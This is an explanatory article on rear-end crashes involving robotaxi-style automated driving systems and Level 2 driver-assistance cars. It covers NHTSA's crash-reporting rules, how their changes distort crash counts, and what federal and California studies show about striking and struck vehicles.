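# Rear-end collisions involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance

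## Two kinds of driving automation and the two sides of a rear-end crash

In a rear-end crash, the front of one vehicle hits the back of the vehicle ahead. A car with driving automation can be the striking or the struck vehicle, and which one it is depends a good deal on the kind of automation. An automated driving system (ADS), such as Waymo's robotaxi system, does all the driving within set conditions. In most recorded rear-end crashes involving ADS vehicles, another driver hit the ADS vehicle from behind. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Federal investigations of Level 2 cars have focused on cars that hit something ahead.

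Both sides of that contrast come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted the crashes that companies had reported to the agency and found that the ADS vehicle was the one hit in 97 percent of the rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its Autopilot investigation, lists 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The two figures can't be compared directly because the crashes were selected differently. Wiacek began with all reported crashes in which an ADS had been engaged, while the Autopilot investigators were looking for a defect and set aside 165 crashes as the fault of another vehicle. Those 165 probably include most of the crashes in which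 a Tesla was hit from behind.

### Who does the driving

The levels of driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that NHTSA has adopted. It splits driving into three jobs: steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The levels differ in whether the driver or the system does each job, and in which of them takes over when something goes wrong.

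| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings or brief emergency action | Drives | Neither |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Neither |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises at all times | Level 2 system |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request | ADS |
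| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger | ADS |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Rides as a passenger | ADS |

For rear-end crashes, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 up the system, rather than the human, is responsible for detecting a stopped car ahead. At Level 2 and below, the human has that responsibility even if the system usually handles stopped cars well.

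Level 3 features count as automated driving systems, even though they still need a person in reserve, because that person need not supervise the driving. SAE International's example is a feature that does all the driving in slow stop-and-go freeway traffic. The person in the driver's seat has to respond only when the system prompts them to intervene or something on the car plainly breaks. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires named companies to report certain crashes, also classifies Level 3 this way. The classification hardly affects the figures, as Wiacek found that only four of 1,493 crashes involved Level 3 prototypes.

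A vehicle's category depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the human, not on whether someone is behind the wheel. Companies often test an ADS with a safety driver aboard, and NHTSA still counts the vehicle as an ADS vehicle, even if the system is a prototype. A robotaxi under test and a Tesla supervised by its owner might therefore look much alike from the street but belong to different categories. Likewise, a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention is still the driver, and the car remains at Level 2.

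Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the product most likely to confuse a newcomer, because it changes lanes and makes turns as well as keeping a car in its lane. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver at all times, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using it. Its crashes therefore belong with those of Autopilot and BlueCruise. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers about the software.

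Automatic emergency braking (AEB) belongs to neither category. It brakes briefly when a collision is imminent, and SAE International leaves it out of the scale because it does no part of the driving on a sustained basis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes, nevertheless lists AEB under "SAE Level 0-1" in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The term "advanced driver assistance systems" (ADAS) is used even less consistently. NHTSA's order limits it to Levels 1 and 2, the NTSB extends it to AEB and simple warnings, and SAE International calls it "too broad and imprecise" for technical definitions.

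AEB and Level 2 driver assistance are defined separately, and in some cars they also operate separately. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that a driver of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E could switch AEB off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. A Level 2 car that fails to stop may therefore have had two systems that could brake, or only one. An ADS is different because avoiding collisions is part of the driving it does.

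An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment. A Mach-E can go from Level 0 to Level 2 and back several times in one trip, so a crash record is of little use unless it shows which system was engaged. Under NHTSA's order, a system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so some crashes in the federal data happened after a human had already taken over.

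### Striking and struck vehicles

In a rear-end crash, the front of the striking vehicle hits the back of the struck vehicle. Two Waymo reports from January 2026 describe crashes in which the robotaxi was struck. In Austin, a robotaxi was waiting at a red light when a van that had stopped behind it moved forward and hit it, according to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In Houston, a robotaxi was slowing for a yellow light when a car hit it from behind, according to another report on Platform Aeronaut.

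In the two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the Ford was the striking vehicle. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10. In Philadelphia a week later, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota in front. The labels apply to each impact separately, so the Hyundai was the struck vehicle in the first impact and the striking vehicle in the second.

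The group of 211 frontal crashes includes more than rear-end crashes. One of the Autopilot cases that NHTSA describes involved a Tesla that hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and another involved a child who had just left a school bus.

News stories and summary tables often say only that a car was "involved in a rear-end crash", without saying whether it struck another vehicle or was struck. Suppose two fleets each have 100 rear-end crashes, but the first was struck in 97 of them and the second did the striking in 97. An engineer studying the first fleet would ask how the cars brake and what drivers behind them expect. For the second, the engineer would ask whether the system detected the obstacle and whether the human was watching.

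NHTSA's order defines "involved" even more broadly. A vehicle is involved in a crash if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact by steering, braking or accelerating. If a robotaxi brakes sharply, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits the second, the robotaxi's operator may have to report a crash even though nothing touched the robotaxi.

The roles also don't settle who is to blame. A driver who follows too closely is an obvious cause of a rear-end crash, but a lead vehicle that brakes hard for no good reason also makes one more likely. The size of that effect depends on the gap between the two cars, and basic mechanics gives a rough estimate of it.

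### The gap a follower needs

Take two vehicles travelling at the same speed *v*, one behind the other. The lead vehicle brakes at rate *b_l* and covers a distance of *v*²/(2*b_l*) before it stops. The follower reacts after a time *t*, during which it covers *vt* at full speed. It then brakes at rate *b_f* and covers another *v*²/(2*b_f*). To avoid contact, the follower may use up the original gap plus the distance that the lead vehicle travelled while stopping, and no more. The smallest safe gap *g* is therefore:

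*g* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b_f*) − *v*²/(2*b_l*)

The formula holds when the lead vehicle brakes at least as hard as the follower. If the follower brakes harder, the two can come closest while both are still moving, and the formula then gives too small a gap.

As an illustration with round values, suppose two vehicles are travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) on a city street. The follower has a reaction time *t* of 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while the lead vehicle brakes at 7 m/s². The follower covers 20.1 m before braking and 15.0 m while braking, and the lead vehicle covers 12.8 m, so the gap has to be about 22 m. If both vehicles braked equally hard, the gap would have to be 20.1 m. The lead vehicle's harder braking therefore adds only about 2 m to the required gap, whereas one more second of delay would add 13 m. If unexpected braking causes crashes at city speeds, it may do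 so largely by catching the following driver unprepared, which lengthens *t*.

On a highway, a vehicle travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) towards one that has already stopped needs 46.9 m to react and 81.6 m to brake, about 129 m in all. The last term is zero because the stopped vehicle covers no braking distance. The total is nearly six times the city figure at little more than twice the speed, partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed and partly because there is no lead-vehicle braking distance to subtract.

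If the same driver has exactly 129 m to stop but reacts late, after 2.5 seconds, the car is still going about 43 mph when it hits.

The Ford crashes happened at speeds like these. According to the NTSB, the car in San Antonio was traveling at 74.7 mph and the one in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. With the same reaction time and braking rate, the San Antonio car would have needed about 143 m to stop. Neither car's records showed braking by the driver or the system before impact. In both cases, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, so the Ford drivers may have had less time to see it clearly than they would have had on an empty road.

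### Shares, rates and ratios

Much of the disagreement about automated vehicles and rear-end crashes arises because writers use different measures, such as shares and rates. A share is a crash type's proportion of all recorded crashes. If 30 of a fleet's 50 crashes are rear-end crashes, their share is 60 percent. A rate is the number of crashes per mile driven. Osmonbekov cites 14 crashes over 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, a rate of one crash of any type for every 57,000 miles.

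The miles in that calculation are the exposure, meaning the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. A car that covers twice the distance has twice the exposure if driving conditions are the same, but they seldom are. A mile of stop-and-go city traffic offers more chances of being hit from behind than a mile of empty freeway. Companies do not have to report their mileage to NHTSA, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for exposure. The counts can be used to calculate shares of reported crashes, but calculating crash rates requires mileage from another source.

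Two invented fleets show how far apart shares and rates can drift.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| All crashes | 50 | 200 |
| Rear-end crashes | 30 | 80 |
| Rear-end share | 60% | 40% |
| Rear-end crashes per million miles | 3 | 4 |

A rate ratio is one rate divided by another. Here it is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75, so Fleet A has 25 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Fleet B.

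An odds ratio compares the make-up of two sets of crashes, so it can be calculated without mileage data. In Fleet A, the odds that a crash is a rear-end crash are 30 to 20, or 1.5. In Fleet B, they are 80 to 120, or about 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

Both results are correct. Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of Fleet A's crashes because its other crashes are rarer, at 2 per million miles against 6 for Fleet B. A reader who saw only the odds ratio could easily conclude that Fleet A is more prone to rear-end crashes, but it has fewer of them per mile than Fleet B.

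Small counts also vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For the rate ratio of 0.75, it runs from roughly 0.49 to 1.14. Since that range includes 1, which would mean equal rates, these counts are consistent with no difference between the fleets. With ten times the miles and crashes, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would shrink to about 0.66 to 0.86.

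## What the US crash-reporting order collects for each category

Most national figures on crashes involving driving automation come from NHTSA's General Order. Under the order, companies must report far more kinds of ADS crash than Level 2 crash. Since June 2025, they have been able to leave out many minor crashes in which another driver hits an ADS vehicle from behind. Two fleets with identical rear-end crashes could therefore have very different records, and a change in the rules can be mistaken for a change in how the vehicles drive.

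### Four versions of the order

The first version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave a different reason for covering each category. An ADS might have poor sensors or software that makes a bad decision. Level 2 cars posed a risk partly because of the "unconventional division of responsibility" between car and driver. NHTSA might treat drivers' overreliance on the system as a sign of a defect if the carmaker could have foreseen it. In both cases the agency wanted early warning of defects that a recall could fix, rather than a measure of crash rates.

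The first version, dated 29 June 2021, gave companies one day to report a serious crash in either category. A crash was serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, which mainly means a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies also had to report all other ADS crashes monthly, however slight the damage, but did not have to report minor Level 2 crashes.

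Less than two months later, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved reporting from a PDF form to a website without changing the criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect on 15 May 2023, gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash if the only serious outcome was a tow-away or an airbag deployment. It also expanded the definition of "engaged" to include failed attempts to switch a system on.

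The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, matters much more for rear-end crashes because it changed which crashes companies must report. It also set a single five-day deadline for serious crashes. According to NHTSA, a company that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### Which crashes companies must report

The table compares the order's second and third amendments. Every row covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

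| Type of crash | Level 2, before 16 June 2025 | Level 2, since then | ADS, before 16 June 2025 | ADS, since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vehicle hits a vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vulnerable road user plays a part, but no vehicle hits them | Yes | No | Yes | Only under the damage rules below |
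| A vehicle needs towing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| None of the above, damage above $1,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| None of the above, damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle hits something or is the only vehicle involved | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| None of the above, damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hits the ADS vehicle | No | No | Yes | No |

A serious outcome counts whether it occurs in the reporting company's vehicle or elsewhere in the crash. If a car runs into the back of a robotaxi and only the car's airbag deploys, the robotaxi's operator still has to report the crash.

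The order now has different rules for tow-aways in the two categories. Suppose a car hits a slower one at moderate speed and has to be towed with a broken radiator, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The company must report this crash within five days if an ADS was engaged, but since June 2025 the manufacturer has not had to report it if a Level 2 system was engaged. A fall in Level 2 reports after that date could therefore come from the new rule, even if the cars crashed as often as before.

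The narrower test for vulnerable road users also affects some rear-end crashes. Under the second amendment, a pedestrian counted as involved if they had allegedly contributed to the crash by influencing how someone drove. A crash in which a Level 2 car braked for a pedestrian and was lightly hit from behind could meet that test, but it would not meet the current one unless one of the vehicles also hit the pedestrian.

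For ADS vehicles, the largest change is in the last row. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its response to public comments on the order, NHTSA says it designed the damage limits to "filter out many incidents in which the subject vehicle was stationary" and another vehicle struck it. An example is a robotaxi that is hit while waiting at a red light.

The exemption is wider than that explanation suggests because it applies whether or not the ADS vehicle was moving. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no good reason and the driver behind scratches its bumper, the company does not have to report the crash if it reasonably expects the damage to be $1,000 or less. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. It defends the exemption on the grounds that companies must still report more severe cases, that it also reviews consumer complaints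 and news stories, and that "fender bender" reports have seldom led to useful action. This reasoning is reasonable for a van that rolls into a parked robotaxi, but weaker for unexpected braking, where repeated minor rear-end crashes might be the first sign of a problem.

NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year, but the two totals use different definitions of a reportable crash. About 2,615 of the ADS crashes, or 48 percent, would come in through the monthly reports, which have no Level 2 equivalent. The other 2,810 include tow-aways, which Level 2 manufacturers can now leave out.

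### The same 100 crashes under different rules

Suppose an ADS fleet and a Level 2 fleet each have the same 100 rear-end crashes. Eighty cause less than $1,000 of damage and involve no hospital trips, tow-aways or vulnerable road users. In 60 of those, another driver hits the fleet's vehicle, and in the other 20, the fleet's vehicle hits another vehicle. An airbag deploys in each of the remaining 20 crashes. The fleet's vehicle is hit in ten of them and hits another vehicle in the other ten. The companies learn of every crash.

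| Role of the fleet's vehicle | Crashes that happen | ADS reports, old rule | ADS reports, new rule | Level 2 reports, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck, damage under $1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Striking, damage under $1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Struck, airbag deploys | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Striking, airbag deploys | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Struck share | 70% | 70% | 25% | 50% |

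Under the old rule, the struck share is 70 percent for the ADS fleet and 50 percent for the Level 2 fleet. Under the new rule, the ADS fleet's share is 25 percent, which is lower than the Level 2 fleet's. The vehicles have behaved identically throughout, so the whole difference comes from the reporting rules.

The ADS share falls this much because the example assumes that all 60 minor struck crashes cause less than $1,000 in damage. If half of them exceeded that amount, the company would still have to report 30, and the struck share would be 57 percent. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so real repair bills may often be above the limit. The example shows that the new rule lowers the share, but not by how much in practice.

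One remedy is to apply the Level 2 test to both fleets and keep only the crashes in which an airbag deployed. Both struck shares are then 50 percent, the correct figure. But this removes 80 of the 100 crashes, leaving small counts and wide confidence intervals. The remedy also fails if either company doesn't know about all of its serious crashes.

### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of. Notice can come from almost any source, including the vehicle's own data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company has to report the crash even if it has not verified the facts. If neither a person nor the vehicle informs the company, the crash is missing from the data.

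Limited crash data is probably a small problem for ADS vehicles, which usually carry many cameras and other sensors and tend to record and transmit a good deal of data. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners and differ widely in how much they record and send to the manufacturer. Some manufacturers get detailed crash data almost at once. Others may never hear of a crash, or may hear of it weeks later from an owner who may not mention that the Level 2 system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

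Two carmakers could each have 50 reportable crashes involving their Level 2 cars. If the first receives data from its cars and learns of 48, while the second relies on its customers and learns of 12, the federal files would show four times as many crashes for the first carmaker.

The missing crashes could distort the share of crashes in which the Level 2 car was struck, as well as the total. Front airbags deploy mainly in frontal impacts, so in a rear-end crash they are more likely to deploy in the striking vehicle. A Level 2 car's airbag data can alert the manufacturer when the car strikes another vehicle, but if the car is hit from behind, the only airbag to deploy may be in the other vehicle. The rules still make that crash reportable, but the Level 2 manufacturer may never find out about it.

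In the 100-crash example, suppose the Level 2 manufacturer learns of all ten striking crashes with an airbag deployment but only four of the ten struck ones. The struck share then drops from 50 percent to 29 percent. This effect makes a high proportion of striking vehicles among Level 2 reports weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers can't measure the size of the effect from the federal data, because the crashes they would need are missing.

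### What the individual records leave uncertain

The 30-second window is long at highway speed, since a car at 70 mph covers about 940 metres in that time. A driver could switch off a Level 2 system, drive more than half a mile and run into a stopped car, and the manufacturer would still have to report a Level 2 crash. NHTSA keeps the window because handing over control takes time and drivers can be confused about which mode the car is in. There is a good argument for some window, because without one the data would omit crashes in which the system disengaged a second before impact.

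Companies have also sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the other way round, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors. The agency used to sort crashes in its online charts by whether the vehicle had an ADS on board, but now sorts them by the type of system the company reported as engaged. When a company has not identified the type, the agency leaves the crash out of both sets of charts and puts it in a separate data file.

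Duplicate reports were a bigger problem before June 2025, because one robotaxi crash could produce separate reports from the vehicle's manufacturer, the ADS developer and the company operating the service. One report is now usually enough, unless another company has materially different information. Updates still create several versions of the same report, so counting rows would overstate the number of crashes. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but the link can fail if a company omits the vehicle identification number or gets it wrong.

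First reports are often incomplete because companies have to file before they know everything. If a company later learns something new about a serious crash, such as how the vehicle was moving beforehand, it must send an update, but it doesn't have to seek out the information. Since the third amendment, companies don't have to update their monthly reports of minor ADS crashes, so an early mistake about a minor rear-end crash may stay in the data.

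Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the system version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Losing the narrative does the most harm to research on rear-end crashes. Researchers may still be able to work out which vehicle struck the other from the fields on damage and movement before the crash. But without the narrative, it is much harder to tell whether the struck vehicle had been waiting at a light or had braked suddenly on an open road.

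### The 2026 requests for change and NHTSA's reply

NHTSA needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information under the order. When it sought a three-year renewal in 2026, it invited comments on the order and received fourteen. Most supported keeping the order and suggested changes. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had already informed many investigations.

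The most useful comments for crash research came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research organisation that insurers fund. It had just tried to use the data to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. It excluded a quarter of the unique records because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It set aside 78 percent of the rest because the crashes were less severe than those people normally report to police.

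Its main request was for companies to report each fleet's monthly mileage by location, which would allow researchers to calculate crash rates and to compare vehicles driving in the same places. It also asked NHTSA to:

- keep one up-to-date record per crash;
- stop companies from redacting whole narratives;
- record the exact automation level in use immediately before impact, so that researchers could pick out crashes in which a human had already taken over;
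- mark whether each report came in under the rules for serious crashes or the monthly rules for minor ones;
- describe damage more precisely, since "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and something like a broken rear windshield in others;
- code the crash type for each vehicle, as other federal crash databases do.

The last of these would help most with rear-end crashes, because researchers could separate striking from struck vehicles without reading thousands of narratives. Marking reports as serious or minor would also help, but the ADS and Level 2 reports would still not be fully comparable. The serious ADS reports would include tow-aways, so researchers would have to remove any crash that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

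NHTSA did not change the reporting requirements. It said the order was an early-warning mechanism for defects and was not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that adding mileage would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it can ask for mileage or the exact automation level when it follows up on a crash. On redactions, it replied that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information, although it will keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims. It also agreed to consider ways of presenting the data more helpfully.

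NHTSA's position makes sense for a single alarming crash, which can justify an investigation whatever the fleet's mileage, but it is less convincing for patterns of crashes. Ten similar rear-end crashes could be a warning sign in a fleet that has driven one million miles but unremarkable in one that has driven 100 million. IIHS similarly argued that better data on crashes and mileage would help the agency find defects, as well as help researchers. For now, researchers often have to get the mileage from the company whose vehicles they are assessing.

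NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but progress has been slow. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, reported that the agency would publish a proposal that November. The third amendment has since extended the order to April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the regulation as planned and wrote of what might happen "if a proposed rule is published". The agency also said it would reconsider the 30-second window as it develops the regulation.

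## Federal counts of rear-end crashes involving automated driving systems

NHTSA's tally of ADS crashes by type covers July 2021 to June 2025, so nearly all of it predates the rule change that let companies omit many minor crashes. Wiacek and a team of analysts classified each crash from the company's written account and the coded fields. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31 percent were rear-end crashes, the most common type. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 21 percent, and a mixed group, mostly crashes in which another driver backed into the ADS vehicle, made up 20 percent.

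The table divides the rear-end crashes by the ADS vehicle's role and by who was in control at impact.

| In control at impact | ADS vehicle struck | ADS vehicle striking |
|---|---|---|
| ADS, no safety driver aboard | 256 | 6 |
| ADS, safety driver aboard | 156 | 0 |
| Safety driver, after deliberately switching the ADS off | 15 | 6 |
| Safety driver, ADS not engaged | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 435 | 12 |

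The cells add up to 447, one more than the total Wiacek gives, but the struck share is 97 percent either way.

The zero in the second row is weaker evidence of ADS performance than it looks, because a safety driver who sees a collision coming will usually take over, and the crash is then counted in the third row. The ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 6 of the 21 crashes in that row. Across all three rows with a safety driver, it was the striking vehicle in 6 of 185 crashes (3 percent), compared with 6 of 262 (2 percent) without a safety driver. The counts don't show whether the ADS had failed to slow down before the six takeovers or whether the safety drivers caused the crashes themselves.

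Wiacek's rear-end category also excludes twelve crashes in which an ADS vehicle ran into a parked vehicle. These are in a separate category, along with impacts with debris, gates and animals. The omission matters for comparisons with Level 2 cars that hit stationary vehicles. Even if all twelve parked vehicles were hit from behind, the ADS vehicle would have been the striking vehicle in only 24 of 459 crashes, or 5 percent.

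As in rear-end crashes, the ADS vehicle was usually the one struck in same-direction sideswipes (94 percent). It was also the struck vehicle in 95 percent of backing crashes, according to Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, another NHTSA presentation of the same data. One reason is that ADS vehicles were stationary, and so could not have run into anything, in about 60 percent of all crashes with the system engaged.

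### What the ADS vehicle was doing when another driver hit it

Most ADS vehicles had stopped before the rear-end crash. Without a safety driver, 78 percent were stationary, 13 percent were moving at a lower constant speed and 9 percent were decelerating. With a safety driver aboard and the ADS engaged, the figures were 68, 15 and 17 percent.

The 9 percent might suggest that braking had little to do with these crashes, but a vehicle that brakes hard and comes to rest half a second before the impact also counts as stopped. The reason for stopping is therefore more informative than the movement alone. The likeliest reading of Wiacek's chart gives these proportions:

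| Why the ADS vehicle had stopped or slowed | No safety driver | Safety driver aboard, ADS engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 39% | 32% |
| Traffic jam | 19% | 4% |
| Stop sign | 13% | 8% |
| Yielding to police, oncoming or crossing traffic | 10% | 24% |
| Slowing for another vehicle or a pedestrian | 9% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 13% |

A following driver can usually see a red light, a traffic jam or a stop sign coming. The ADS was stopping or slowing for one of these in about 71 percent of the crashes without a safety driver and 44 percent of those with one. Yielding and slowing for someone else are harder to anticipate from behind, particularly if the ADS passes up a gap in traffic that a human would have taken. They account for 19 percent of the crashes without a safety driver and 43 percent of those with one.

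The crashes with and without a safety driver come from different periods. About half of those with a safety driver aboard and the ADS engaged happened in 2021 and 2022, while nearly four-fifths of those without a safety driver happened in 2024 and the first half of 2025. The software, companies and cities all changed in between. Any of these changes could explain the difference between the two groups, so it is not enough to conclude that removing the safety driver made the vehicles more predictable.

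Rear-end crashes make up 57 percent of crashes with a safety driver aboard and the ADS engaged, but 25 percent of those without a safety driver. Much of the gap comes from other kinds of minor crash. Robotaxis in service often stop at kerbs, where other drivers back into them or clip doors that passengers have just opened. These crashes lower the rear-end share but do not change the rate of rear-end crashes.

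The number of crashes of all types also grew, from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024. Espeland links the increase in driverless crashes to an increase in miles driven, and stresses that the figures are descriptive statistics with "no safety claims". The figures cannot show whether other drivers hit ADS vehicles more often than they hit human-driven ones.

### What the California test fleets showed earlier

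An early attempt to answer that question was possible in California because, from 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated vehicles to report their crashes and their mileage. NHTSA does not require them to report mileage.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analysed the first 26 crash reports, 22 of them filed by Google. Rear-end crashes made up 62 percent of the crashes, compared with about 30 percent for conventional vehicles. The test car was usually stopped or nearly stopped, and in 60 percent of all the crashes the two vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph. A test car struck the vehicle ahead in only one rear-end crash, and a human was driving it at the time. *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances* (Boggs, 2019) also found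 that rear-end crashes were the most common type in the California reports.

Favarò and colleagues argued that automation was preventing other types of crash, leaving rear-end crashes as a larger share of the total. That could produce a 62 percent share, but so could other drivers hitting the fleet unusually often, and the share alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used the mileage reports to calculate crash rates from 256 crash reports filed up to March 2020. For a human baseline, Goodall used a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers between 2012 and 2014. The recordings captured light bumps that nobody would have reported to police, so they were a fairer match for California's reports than police records. The volunteers included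 too many young and old drivers, so Goodall weighted the results to match the ages of US licence holders.

| Vehicles | Struck from behind, per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test vehicles, all companies | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
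| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Other drivers rear-ended the test vehicles 4.8 times as often per mile as they rear-ended human-driven cars. Fewer crashes of other types therefore can't fully explain the test vehicles' high share of rear-end crashes.

But much of the difference probably came from where the test vehicles drove. The ratio falls to 2.3 when they are compared with human drivers in business and industrial areas. Waymo's rate was about 37 percent above that baseline, and the confidence intervals overlap. Cruise's rate was far higher, but the urban baseline is calculated from only about five crashes, and downtown San Francisco is denser than most places the study classed as urban. Goodall could not rule out that traffic density explained Cruise's figure.

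Goodall then separated stopped from moving vehicles. Other drivers hit stationary test vehicles 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 times for human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. The rates for moving vehicles were closer, at 8.4 for test vehicles and 6.5 for human-driven cars. Goodall inferred that, if the automation contributed to these crashes, the problem was more likely where and when the vehicles stopped than how hard they braked. An example might be a full stop before a right turn on red, which many human drivers skip.

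The inference is plausible, but the human baseline behind it looks unreliable. About 18 percent of the struck cars in Goodall's human data were stationary, compared with 65 percent of the struck human-driven vehicles in the police-reported crashes that another researcher, Jang, later used. The two sources record crashes of different severity and may define "stopped" differently. Still, if the true proportion is nearer to 65 percent, the test vehicles' high rate of being hit while stationary is less distinctive. Waymo's vehicles were stationary in 79 percent of the crashes in which they were struck from behind and Cruise's in 30 percent, so a conclusion about the combined fleet may not apply to either company.

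These were also early test vehicles, usually with a trained driver who could intervene. In 18 of the 122 rear-end crashes that Goodall counted as automated, the driver had taken control just before impact. Excluding those 18 crashes lowers the rate to 14.5 per million miles.

### Comparing striking rates without mileage

Few ADS companies now publish the mileage needed for calculations like Goodall's. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead used quasi-induced exposure, which treats the number of times a group's vehicles are hit as a stand-in for how much they drive.

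The reasoning starts from the fact that a driver has little control over being hit from behind. Suppose every vehicle on the road gets hit at the same rate *k* per mile. If ADS vehicles drive *m* miles, other vehicles will hit them *km* times. If ADS vehicles run into the vehicle ahead at a rate *r* per mile, they will do so *rm* times. Dividing the second count by the first gives:

striking crashes ÷ struck crashes = *rm* ÷ *km* = *r*/*k*

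The mileage cancels out. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio must be about 1, because an ordinary two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, and nearly all vehicles on the road have human drivers. Human drivers' striking rate is therefore also *k*, and *r*/*k* compares the ADS with them directly. The human ratio doesn't measure how safely people drive, since it would still be about 1 if everyone had twice as many rear-end crashes.

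Jang reduced 3,773 company filings to 2,450 separate crashes up to August 2026. Jang could compare only the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers' crashes, because the federal sample of police-reported crashes ended in 2024. The main calculation included only crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, a tow-away or an airbag deployment, so that crashes that only scratched a bumper were not compared with police-reported ones.

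ADS vehicles with no driver on board hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.05 to 0.23). If the method's assumption holds, they hit the vehicle ahead about 88 percent less often than human drivers with the same exposure.

Wiacek's totals imply a much lower ratio of 12 to 435, or 0.03. Jang's severity limit probably explains part of the difference, since it excludes the many light bumps from behind. Jang also identified the striking vehicle from the recorded areas of damage, which can contradict the company's narrative.

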